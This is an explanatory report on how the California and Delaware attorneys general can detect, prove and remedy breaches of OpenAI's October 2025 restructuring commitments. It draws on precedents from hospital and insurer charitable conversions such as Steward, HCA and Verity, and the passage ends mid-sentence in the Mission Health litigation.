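# Enforcing and monitoring the attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring

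## Who supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, and what was agreed in October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that can do most human work as well as people can. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research on a larger scale, and kept control of it. By late 2024 OpenAI's leaders wanted a more conventional business that investors would fund more readily. On October 28, 2025, they completed a transaction known as the Recapitalization, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests.

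Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, could have gone to court to try to stop the transaction. In return for promises, each instead gave a non-objection, a decision not to oppose the deal in court. A non-objection is less than a formal approval and much less than a court order. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the "California memorandum", on terms dated October 27. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, the "Delaware statement", and announced it the next day. This report calls the promises in the two documents the "2025 commitments".

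### Why a charity answers to the attorney general

Shareholders can sue directors who enrich themselves at an ordinary company's expense, and the beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a dishonest trustee. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to act for themselves, so someone else has to act for them. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court described the beneficiaries of a charitable trust as "ordinarily indefinite and therefore unable to enforce the trust".

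English law made the attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, responsible for supervising charities, and American states inherited the arrangement. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, traces this history in an excerpt from the institute's draft restatement of charity law (restatements are summaries of the law that judges often consult). Early English courts let the attorney general represent the public as the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, and the authority now covers charities of any legal form. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2021) gives examples of wrongs that only the attorney general can pursue, such as a trustee taking scholarship money meant for poor children, or a fundraiser spending donations for cancer research on private gain.

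As The ALI Adviser explains, an attorney general does not run a charity and may not replace its directors' judgment with the state's own on matters within their discretion. The office can investigate, obtain documents and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for records or testimony. Beyond that, its formal power is to ask a court to act. If Bonta or Jennings wanted to use this authority to make OpenAI withdraw a model or dismiss a director, they would have to persuade a judge to order it.

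A few other people can sometimes sue on a charity's behalf. In California they include the charity's own directors and officers, and any "relator", an outsider whom the attorney general has permitted to sue. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), Debra Turner had sued four fellow directors of a San Diego foundation over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. At the next board election, the four nominated one another and left Turner out. Two lower courts held that she had lost the right to continue the suit because she was no longer a director. The state's supreme court reversed them, partly because it did not think the attorney general alone could meet the need for enforcement. Most states allow current directors to bring such suits, according to Mayer in *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*.

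These alternatives look weak for OpenAI. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so California's list may not apply to it in full, and most of its directors also sit on the board of the business they would be suing over. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, applied to Bonta for relator status in connection with their own lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta refused in April 2025, and OpenAI's lawyers promptly notified the federal judge in that case in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). In practice, supervision of the charity rests mostly with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

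### Why two states are involved

Delaware has a role because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there, and Delaware law sets its directors' duties. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That authority is old, and charities seldom contest it. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a 1979 dispute over who should manage the institute, the institute conceded the attorney general's power to see that a Delaware charity is properly run. The Delaware Courts (2026) restated the duty in a case about the date of one foundation director's election. California's claim rests on where the charity operates and keeps its assets. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney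 general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, and the state's supervision statute extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The extent of that power over a Delaware corporation was unsettled in 2025. That May, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta to answer a petition from opponents of its plans, and listed the scope of the California office's authority and the choice between California and Delaware law among the points the petitioners had raised. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California.

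### The structure after closing

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), and the business is OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"). They appear in the agreements as "the NFP" and "the PBC". The shares that give control of the company are different from those that give ownership of its profits.

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which only it can use to appoint directors. It can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain, the coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this power is not exclusive. The company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

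At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company's ordinary stock, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. New investment can reduce the Foundation's percentage. After the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. Such dilution does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares.

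The Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In July 2026, two more directors joined both boards. On September 9, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board and to the committee, with only observer status at the company. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation had 11 directors by October, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

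The attorneys general supervise the Foundation because it is a charity. The company is not, so under charity law they reach it through the Foundation's directors, who owe duties to the mission and the public when they appoint the company's board or review a model's safety. If those directors failed to use their powers, an attorney general could in principle step in. But nine of the 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be answering for their oversight of themselves.

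### What OpenAI promised

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and matches most of them paragraph by paragraph across the two documents. They fall into five groups.

- Control: the Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the company needs its written approval for steps such as selling material assets or creating new stock that votes on directors. A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the safety committee's chair must serve on the Foundation's board alone.
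- Mission: the company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles it will use to carry that mission out.
- Safety decisions: on safety and security issues the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
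- Resources for the Foundation: the company supplies, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- Notice and reporting: the company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, senior people meet the attorneys general's staff regularly, and the Foundation gives at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes.

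California also obtained a promise that both headquarters would stay in the state.

### What changed at closing

The attorneys general won these terms while OpenAI still needed something from them. Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert, and hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business to the company and become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and kept the nonprofit in charge, and negotiations continued for months afterward.

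Both sides credit the talks with changing the result. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general described "extensive negotiations" and concessions on charitable assets and safety. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes because of the discussions and that he thought OpenAI was better for them.

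A state in that position can often get what it wants just by threatening to sue, because even a weak case can delay by months a closing that investors are waiting for. Once the deal has closed, delay helps the party that wanted it, because the business operates under its new structure while the state investigates and litigates. New shareholders invest relying on that structure, and a judge may grow more reluctant to disturb it with each year that passes.

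In the California memorandum, Bonta also agreed not to object to the Recapitalization, on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts and that nothing material changed. He reserved all other rights, so the state can still act against OpenAI. But an attorney general who wants to reopen the transaction must first find something wrong with the information OpenAI supplied, or some other legal ground.

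Not For Private Gain thought that oversight might increase in practice. The attorneys general used to have only general charity law to enforce against OpenAI, but now they also have specific written promises and regular meetings where they can ask about them. Jennings warned after the closing that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The coalition has a point about access to information, and a written promise is easier to enforce than a broad duty of loyalty. But neither restores the leverage the states had in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI could not comfortably proceed until they were satisfied.

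Since closing, an attorney general who suspects a broken promise has had three separate jobs to do.

Detection means learning that an event may have breached a commitment. This is easy for some promises. For example, anyone could check the list of directors to see whether the Foundation had named a second person who served only on its board, which it did about seven weeks before the deadline. But if the company's directors approved a risky model because a delay would have cost too much revenue, they would breach the promise to consider only the mission, and nobody outside the room might ever find out.

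Proof means showing a court, with admissible evidence, what happened and why that conduct falls short of the promise. A rumor or a worried former employee may be enough to start an inquiry, but a judge will want minutes, messages and sworn testimony. In the risky-model example, the state would have to show what the directors considered when they voted. The directors could reply that they honestly judged the release to be good for humanity.

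To get a remedy, the attorney general has to ask a court for an order that would repair the harm or prevent more of it, and persuade a judge that the law allows it. That depends partly on the legal form of the two agreements, which no court entered as an order. The order also has to come in time, because an order to hold back a model does little good if the model has been in public use for a year. A state can also sue on grounds other than the 2025 commitments. In November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

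## Conditions on insurer and hospital conversions, from the 1990s to 2015

OpenAI's restructuring is a charitable conversion, a transaction that moves a charity's business or assets into for-profit hands. Most American experience with enforcing conditions on these deals comes from health care, where nonprofit insurers and hospitals have been selling or converting since the 1990s. When an insurer converted, officials could protect the public largely by moving the charity's full value into a foundation first. The public was harder to protect in hospital deals, because a new foundation is little help to a town that has lost its emergency room. Attorneys general therefore began to ask hospital buyers for promises that would run for years after the closing.

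### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that owned 80% of a for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks. In the mid-1990s it set out to become a for-profit business itself. It needed approval from Gary Mendoza, the commissioner of the state's Department of Corporations, rather than from the attorney general. By law, a converting insurer had to fund one or more charities equal in value to the old nonprofit, according to Sullivan's Los Angeles Business Journal article *Foundation*.

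The two sides disagreed widely about that value. Blue Cross first proposed giving a foundation $100 million, according to Consumer Reports (2013), and the commissioner rejected the offer. The department hired independent consultants to help value the company and design the new charities. Blue Cross eventually agreed to hand over all of its assets, more than $3.2 billion, in cash and shares in the new for-profit company, according to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) by the advocacy group Community Catalyst.

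In September 1995 Mendoza approved a $3.2 billion charity together with a merger between WellPoint and another insurer, but the merger fell apart and left the charity's future in doubt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. In February 1996 the companies proposed a restructuring without a merger partner. Regulators still required Blue Cross to dedicate its 80% stake to charity, the newspaper reported in *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). The conversion went through that year, and the assets went to two foundations that still operate. One of them, The California Endowment, now has more than $3 billion.

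A one-time transfer like this is much easier to enforce than a promise about conduct. Anyone can check on the closing date whether the cash and shares have arrived, and the regulator can withhold approval until they do, so nobody has to monitor the company for years afterward. A later commissioner with other priorities can do little damage, because the foundations own the assets and have their own boards and lawyers. By contrast, an owner that promises to keep a hospital open has to keep that promise every year, and may save money by breaking it.

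If a regulator accepts too low a valuation for the transfer, it will probably never recover the difference, and the transfer does not control how the business behaves afterward. OpenAI's restructuring included a transfer as one protection, the Foundation's stake in the company, which was complete at closing. It also included promises about safety decisions, which depend on what the company does from then on.

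### California's consent law for hospitals

In 1996, California lawmakers added an article to the state's *Corporations Code*, beginning at section 5914, that requires a nonprofit running a health facility to notify the attorney general and obtain written consent before it agrees to sell. The attorney general can consent, refuse, or consent with conditions. *Corporations Code section 5917* lists the factors to weigh, including whether the charity is getting fair market value, whether the proceeds will go to the purposes for which it held the assets, and whether the attorney general's office has received enough information to judge.

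The attorney general has a stronger position in a hospital sale than Bonta had with OpenAI. The sale cannot lawfully close without the attorney general's consent, so the office can block it without going to court.

For two decades the article contained no express remedy against a buyer that obtained consent and then ignored the conditions. The California Legislature (2014) put an enforcement section into an earlier bill, but the provision now in force came from *AB651*, a 2017 act. Under *Corporations Code section 5926*, the attorney general "shall be entitled to specific performance", a court order to do what was promised rather than pay money for not doing it. The office can also get injunctions, and it recovers its attorney's fees and costs for each violation it remedies.

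Courts normally award money for a broken contract and order performance only when money would be inadequate, so without a statute like section 5926, a buyer can argue that it should pay damages instead of meeting the condition. A state office with a small budget can also more easily afford a long case if the other side will pay for it. Section 5926 does not settle how long conditions last or what a buyer must report, so the attorney general has to write those terms into each consent. The article containing section 5926 applies only to health facilities, so these remedies do not automatically apply to the California memorandum.

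### Health Midwest and HCA

In Kansas City, the attorneys general of two states got their terms by settling lawsuits, which is closer to OpenAI's case. Health Midwest, a nonprofit, owned nine hospitals in the area and lacked the capital to maintain and expand them. In November 2002 it agreed to sell them to HCA, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, for $1.125 billion. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals decision in *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC* (2017), HCA promised to spend, or commit to spend, at least $300 million on capital improvements in the first two years and at least $50 million in each of the next three. It also agreed to report on its spending every year and to immediately pay any shortfall that a report showed. HCA made promises about charity care as well.

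Four days after signing the agreement to sell to HCA, Health Midwest sued the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas, who were claiming a say over the proceeds. The Kansas attorney general objected to the decision to sell, the terms, and the plan to put the proceeds into a single Missouri foundation, according to the Kansas court's decision in *Health Midwest v. Kline*. Missouri's attorney general, Jay Nixon, reached a memorandum of understanding with Health Midwest in January 2003, and the sale closed on March 31. A fuller settlement replaced the memorandum in July, giving 80% of the net proceeds to a new Missouri foundation, now called Health Forward, and the rest to a Kansas foundation. Nixon reserved the right to monitor HCA's compliance and enforce its obligations.

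The settlement also came with a draft agreement, which HCA, Health Midwest and the two foundations signed in February 2004. It entitled each of them to specific performance of the sale contract. This mattered more than Nixon's reserved right, because Health Forward, rather than Nixon, sued HCA in October 2009, more than six years after the closing. In *Health Care Foundation Files Lawsuit Against HCA*, Health Forward put HCA's total obligations to the region at more than $750 million.

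HCA first argued that Health Forward had no right to sue, because the 2004 agreement had passed on Health Midwest's duties under the contract but not its rights. The courts rejected this, and the appeals court relied on the clause about specific performance. The main dispute was over what counted toward HCA's spending promise. HCA counted the cost of two new hospitals it had built, while Health Forward argued that the promise covered only improvements to the hospitals HCA had bought. HCA also counted sums that it had listed in its annual reports to Health Midwest only as planned spending.

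The trial judge, John Torrence, heard more than two weeks of evidence and in January 2013 issued 140 pages of findings, largely in Health Forward's favor. A court-appointed special master then supervised an accounting that took most of the next three years. In December 2015 Torrence ordered HCA to pay about $433.7 million, including $167.1 million in interest on the shortfall.

In January 2017 the appeals court cut this to $188.1 million. It held that new hospitals did count, since the contract measured spending by HCA's own accounting policies, and under normal accounting rules a new building is a capital expense. But it also held that a statement in an annual report that HCA planned to spend money did not commit HCA to spending it. The court also struck out the interest for the years before judgment. The remaining award covered a $165.7 million shortfall from the first two years, plus legal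 fees and costs.

The court counted the new hospitals and found that HCA had spent more than $450 million within the five years, but had broken its promise by spending too slowly. HCA argued that having to pay for the delay was a penalty, which courts will not enforce. The judges answered that the timetable was part of what HCA had agreed to give in exchange for the hospitals.

HCA settled within weeks for $160 million, more than seven years after the lawsuit began and nearly 14 years after the sale. Health Forward received about $173.5 million in total, including $13.5 million from an earlier settlement in the case, according to KCUR's *Kansas City Health Care Foundation, HCA Settle Litigation For $160 Million* (2017). The parties had resolved the charity-care dispute in February 2015, when HCA maintained that it had "fully satisfied and exceeded" its obligations (KCUR, 2015).

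Health Forward won, but it had advantages that few enforcers of charitable conditions have. The promise it enforced specified a sum of money and a deadline. The contract also set the consequence of missing that deadline, so Health Forward did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. Proving harm would have been difficult, because Torrence had found that HCA made every necessary improvement to the old hospitals. Health Forward could also draw on an endowment for the case, which took more than $22 million in fees and costs, and it stood to keep whatever it won. An attorney general would have had to find the money and staff while meeting many other demands, over the terms of several officeholders.

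The closest counterpart in OpenAI's case is the Foundation, which has a large stake in the company and a direct interest in whether it keeps its commitments. But the Foundation is unlikely to sue, because its board overlaps with the company's.

### Caritas Christi and Steward

Caritas Christi was a Catholic nonprofit that ran six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts. By 2010 it had outdated buildings, heavy debts, and underfunded pension plans covering about 13,000 current and former employees. It agreed to sell nearly everything to Steward, a new company affiliated with the private equity firm Cerberus. State law required the attorney general, Martha Coakley, to review the sale, and a justice of the state's highest court had to approve it.

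The Massachusetts *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) put the price at about $495 million, which Steward paid by taking on or paying off Caritas's debts, pension obligations and other liabilities. Some commenters wanted Steward to fund community foundations as well. Attorney General Coakley declined to require this, reasoning that Steward was already taking on most of a charity's burdens while also paying taxes. The sale therefore created no foundation like Health Forward, with its own money and a reason to sue. Protecting the public depended on Steward's promises about its conduct, and Coakley obtained the right to enforce them herself because Caritas might not have the resources to do so after the sale.

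Steward made similar promises when it bought two more nonprofit hospitals, Morton and Quincy, in 2011. The terms varied widely in length:

| Promise | Term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Not to sell the Caritas system or any of its hospitals, or borrow to pay dividends | Three years from November 2010 | Term ended in 2013 |
| Spend or commit $400 million on the Caritas system | Four years | Steward reported $423 million |
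| Keep the six Caritas hospitals open | Three years, then two more unless a hospital kept losing money and Steward followed a long notice procedure | All six open in December 2015 |
| Keep Quincy's hospital open | Ten years from October 2011, with a possible exit after about seven | Closed in December 2014 |
| Cooperate with state monitoring, and pay $1.5 million toward it | Five years | Reports in 2013 and 2015 |

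Coakley's office published the first monitoring reports in January 2013. Maura Healey had succeeded her by the time the second set appeared in December 2015. In *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reviewed each promise and found Steward in compliance with nearly all of them, but on several points the evidence was Steward's own account. The office accepted the $423 million "based on this reported information", with no special master to test it, even though the promise used the same loose wording, "spend or commit to spend", that Health Forward and HCA were then disputing in Missouri. At Quincy, Steward had counted a $38 million "payment to make creditors whole" as capital spending. The office checked and found that Steward had met its target even without that payment.

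The closure of Quincy was the clear breach. In November 2014, about three years into its ten-year promise, Steward announced that it would close the hospital by the end of the year, with less notice than state law required. The state's public health department approved the closure plan. In January 2015 the attorney general's office waived the promise, and in return Steward agreed to run an emergency facility in Quincy until the end of 2016 and to offer urgent and primary care there until October 2018. The office had easily detected the breach and had a contractual right to enforce the promise. But Quincy lost $63 million in 2014 and had already closed by the time of the waiver, so a partial substitute was probably the best the state could get.

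The 2015 reports also showed that Steward was in financial trouble. Its annual loss had grown from $33 million in 2012 to $78 million in 2014, and it ended 2014 with enough cash for just over two days of operations. The conditions in the 2010 statement did not require Steward to keep a minimum amount of cash, so the office could describe the decline but could not treat it as a breach. The office concluded that "the most dire of these concerns have not come to pass", and its monitoring ended.

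Less than a year later, Steward began selling its hospitals' land and buildings in a series of deals worth billions of dollars, according to *The Steward Health Care Report* from Senator Markey's office. In such a deal, a hospital sells its property for cash and then rents it back. Axios explained in *An end to the Steward saga — in Massachusetts* (2024) that these deals offer quick cash, but the land price may be inflated and the hospital may later be unable to pay the rent.

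The ban on selling any of the Caritas hospitals had expired in November 2013, two years before the monitoring ended. Local leaders had wanted the ban to last five to seven years, according to Brookings' *Steward Timeline* (2026). A seven-year ban would still have been in force when the property sales began. Steward might have argued that selling a building and renting it back did not count as selling the hospital, but it would still have had to make that case to the attorney general.

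The state also had trouble getting financial information from Steward. Hospital systems in Massachusetts must file audited financial statements with the state every year. The attorney general's office had seen Steward's 2014 accounts for its own review, but noted that Steward had still not filed them with the state's health data agency eight months after they were due. In early 2024, after the monitoring had ended, Healey, by then governor, demanded the audited statements in a letter published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, and wrote that Steward had refused "for years" to release them. Steward sent other records but replied that it did not have the audited statements, according to CBS News' *Steward fails to submit financial data by Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's deadline*.

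Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 and put all 31 of its hospitals, by then in several states, up for sale. A year later, five had permanently closed, according to Healthcare Dive. Who was to blame remains in dispute. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, in *The Pillaging of Steward Health Care* (2024), faults Cerberus, which owned Steward until 2020, and regulators who approved the sale over local opposition. Cerberus, in its *Letter to Senate HELP Committee* (2024), replied that Steward was "financially healthy with substantial liquidity" when the firm gave up control.

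The conditions did some good. Coakley had found that without the sale at least one Caritas hospital would probably close and the pensions would stay at risk. Five years later, all six hospitals were open and the pensions had federal insurance. But the attorney general had secured protection only for a fixed period, and the most damaging decisions came after it ended.

The conditions in these cases weakened in several ways, most plainly by expiring. In Kansas City, the accounting was contested, and a promise to spend $450 million by a stated date took more than seven years of litigation to enforce. In Massachusetts, reports were withheld, so officials could not see how badly Steward was doing while they could still have intervened. The 2025 commitments could run into similar trouble, since the Foundation's control depends on its keeping the Class N shares, the company's duty to support the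 Foundation is far vaguer than the Kansas City spending promise, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about safety decisions.

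## Conditions tested by bankruptcy, expiry dates and lawsuits, from 2015 to today

Steward's main promises to Massachusetts had expired by the time it went bankrupt. In other states, conditions were still in force when bankruptcies and lawsuits began, and courts had to decide how far they could be enforced. The closest parallel to OpenAI is a hospital sale in North Carolina, where the attorney general also negotiated changes to the deal and then issued a non-objection. The earliest rulings came from California, under its hospital consent law.

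### Gardens Regional and free-and-clear sales

A company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy can sell its property if it gives the court a sound business reason. Buyers pay more for property that nobody else has a claim on, so section 363(f) of the federal Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell "free and clear" of anyone else's "interest in such property." Carlton Fields' *Reducing Hospital Regulatory Burdens Through Bankruptcy Sales* explains that the buyer then owns the property without the burdens the seller had.

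A bankruptcy sale can remove an attorney general's condition in the same way if the judge finds that the condition is an interest in the property and that one of the grounds in section 363(f) applies. In the California cases, the ground was that other law would have allowed a sale without the condition. The Bankruptcy Code also requires a nonprofit to follow state law on transfers of nonprofit property, so a federal bankruptcy judge ends up interpreting state charity law. If the sale closes before an appeal court rules, a good-faith buyer keeps the property even if the appeal succeeds, unless a court has put the sale on hold.

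Gardens Regional was a 137-bed nonprofit hospital in Hawaiian Gardens, near Los Angeles, that treated many poor patients. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2016, and the court approved its sale to Strategic Global Management, a for-profit company, for about $19.5 million. That November the attorney general's office consented to the sale on the condition that the buyer provide $2.25 million of charity care and about $860,000 of community benefits every year for six years. The buyer also had to take on at least $2.4 million that the hospital owed under a fee program.

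These terms added about $21 million to the cost, according to the *Memorandum of Decision Finding That the Debtor Is Not Required to Obtain* (2017) from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California. Gardens had provided only about $500,000 of charity care in 2015. The hospital, the buyer and two unions asked the office to relax the terms, and it refused. In January 2017 the buyer withdrew, the hospital ran short of cash, and the court let it close. The last patients had left by February 2.

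The hospital then found a buyer, for about $6.7 million, that hoped to reopen it using what remained, mainly a cheap lease, some equipment and a suspended license. The attorney general's office argued that it had to approve this sale too, because otherwise a nonprofit could close briefly, sell without oversight and let the buyer reopen. Judge Ernest Robles disagreed because the consent law covered a facility that "is" operated to treat patients, and this one had closed. He doubted that other hospitals would copy the tactic, since closing had destroyed about $8 million in value.

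Robles also held that the attorney general's claimed power to impose conditions was an interest in property, which the sale could remove. He relied on cases that had treated other legal burdens the same way, including coal companies' duty to help pay for retired miners' health care. The state asked him to pause the sale while it appealed. He refused because the bankrupt hospital badly needed the money, though he accepted that the appeal would probably become pointless once the sale closed. A district court dismissed the appeal in January 2018.

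By December 2018, California lawmakers had closed the gap by extending the consent law to cover a nonprofit's hospital whether or not it was still operating. Robles called the original terms "onerous and unrealistic", and they did drive away a buyer who would have kept the hospital open. But Gardens was losing money before the attorney general became involved, so it might have closed anyway.

### Verity Health

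Verity went bankrupt three years after its conditions took effect in 2015. That year, the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital backed a restructuring of six struggling hospitals that had belonged to a Catholic nonprofit. The attorney general's office consented to the restructuring but set 21 conditions for O'Connor Hospital in San Jose and 22 for St. Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy. Both hospitals had to offer emergency services for ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale*. The conditions were written to bind "any and all current and future owners".

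Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, and Santa Clara County agreed to buy O'Connor and St. Louise for $235 million. Verity's bankers emailed more than 170 possible buyers, but nobody else bid. Under its contract, the county could withdraw unless the court removed the conditions. Xavier Becerra, by then the attorney general, objected to removing them but agreed not to enforce five of them against the county, including those on charity care and pensions.

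On December 14, while talks about the other conditions continued, the attorney general's office told the court that, given its recent explanation of the conditions, he "does not object to the sale to the County of Santa Clara". At the hearing five days later, his lawyers called that filing "inartfully drafted" and said he did object to removing the conditions.

In its *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California held Becerra to what he had filed. Robles found that Becerra had waived his objection and that Verity and the county had fairly relied on his words. They could not have known, Robles wrote, that "he did not object except to the extent that he did object". A senior lawyer in Becerra's office swore that she had explained his real position to the county about ten minutes before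 the filing deadline. The county's lawyer swore that the two offices had agreed to remove the conditional wording. Robles declined to consider either account because he thought a party as sophisticated as the attorney general should mean what it files.

He then explained why the state would have lost even without the filing. The conditions were an interest in the property because maintaining set levels of emergency or cardiac care costs an owner money. The consent law covered sales to for-profit and similar private buyers, not to counties.

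Becerra replied that the conditions bound future owners by their own terms, and that section 5926 of the Corporations Code let him enforce them "to the fullest extent provided by law". Robles answered that an attorney general cannot expand the office's powers by writing a clause into the conditions, that some other law had to bind the new owner, and that Becerra had not identified one. Robles also thought the public faced less risk than in a sale to a for-profit company, because California counties have a legal duty to care for the poor.

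Becerra said the decision "strips our office of the authority to protect patients" when hospitals pass to public bodies, according to Legal Newsline's *L.A. bankruptcy court denies California's request for stay in Verity Health System*. A federal district judge refused to halt the sale (Los Angeles Times, 2019), and it closed on March 1, 2019.

Strategic Global Management, which had tried to buy Gardens, was the proposed buyer of Verity's other four hospitals and had agreed in advance to only some of the conditions. In November 2019 Robles allowed a sale without the conditions Strategic had not accepted, and Becerra waived his right to appeal, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California (2019). Strategic then missed a court deadline to complete the purchase. In January 2020 Verity closed one of the four, the 366-bed St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles.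 Verity and Strategic went to court over who was to blame, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investor makes $50M bid for 2 California hospitals*.

Prime Healthcare bought St. Francis Medical Center, in Lynwood, for more than $350 million. Becerra had set 21 conditions and Verity challenged three of them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Robles overruled Becerra's objections in August 2020. Verity, Prime and Becerra also settled Verity's motion about the conditions, and the court approved their agreement in its *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion*. So the attorney general still had some bargaining power before a judge who had repeatedly ruled against the office.

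Robles decided both bankruptcy cases, and other courts do not have to follow him. But if OpenAI sold its models in bankruptcy, a buyer could argue that the 2025 commitments did not come with them. Verity's conditions show that a clause binding future owners might not settle the question. Becerra's mistake also matters for any deal that rests on a non-objection, because a judge may read "does not object" more broadly than the state intended.

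### Mission Health and HCA

Mission Health was a nonprofit with six hospitals in western North Carolina. In August 2018 it agreed to sell them for $1.5 billion to HCA, the chain that had bought Health Midwest's hospitals in Kansas City. North Carolina had no equivalent of California's consent law, but a charity selling most of its property had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice, which the office could extend by another 30. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023) calls this a "limited review".

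Josh Stein, the attorney general, nevertheless won substantial changes. HCA had promised to keep certain services at the smaller local hospitals for five years. Stein got this extended to ten, with a more specific list of services, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General’s Office negotiations*. HCA also promised to build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital in Asheville. Stein obtained an independent monitor and the right to enforce the agreement himself. He issued a letter of non-objection on January 16, 2019, and the sale closed two weeks later.

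He did not change one important clause, which left the word "discontinue" undefined. It said that for ten years HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" listed services at Mission Hospital, the system's main hospital in Asheville. Those services included cancer care, and emergency and trauma care "generally consistent with" the hospital's existing trauma program.

Enforcing these promises fell first to Dogwood Health Trust, a foundation set up to receive the sale proceeds. If Dogwood did not act within 40 days of a warning from the attorney general, he could sue in its name. This gave the state a backup, but it also added a step that HCA could later dispute.

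Stein's office received more than 500 complaints over several years. In September 2023 Walters (2023), a lawyer in the office, pressed HCA about its plans for cancer patients. HCA resisted a formal demand for information, which its lawyers called "legally improper and unenforceable", according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA lawyers blast AG's investigative demand as legally improper*. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein's Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023) records that Stein warned Dogwood on October 31 that he believed HCA was in breach, and that he sued on December 14. He asked the court to order HCA to restore emergency and cancer services to their level before the sale.

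HCA replied that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", according to Jones in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*. On this reading, HCA would keep its promise unless it eliminated a listed service completely.

Buncombe County, where the hospital stands, tried to join the case because long emergency-room waits had sometimes left it without an available ambulance. WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024) reported that the court refused, partly because the county was not a party to the purchase agreement. The people who depended on the hospital therefore had to rely on Dogwood and the state to enforce the agreement.

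Stein became governor in January 2025. According to Jones's *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*, Stein's successor as attorney general, Jeff Jackson, kept the case going and said some of HCA's lawyers had reportedly hoped for a change of course.

Both sides asked Judge Julianna Theall Earp of the N.C. Business Court to decide the main issues without a trial. She mostly declined on July 27, 2026, in her *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). She found both readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and the negotiating history inconclusive. Mission's chief executive had written to HCA that his board expected "Mission Hospital as we know it" to continue for at least ten years, but in the same emails he accepted that HCA would agree only to a literal list of services. HCA's internal checklists described a duty to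 continue services "currently provided", although its lead negotiator testified that the list set no particular level or volume.

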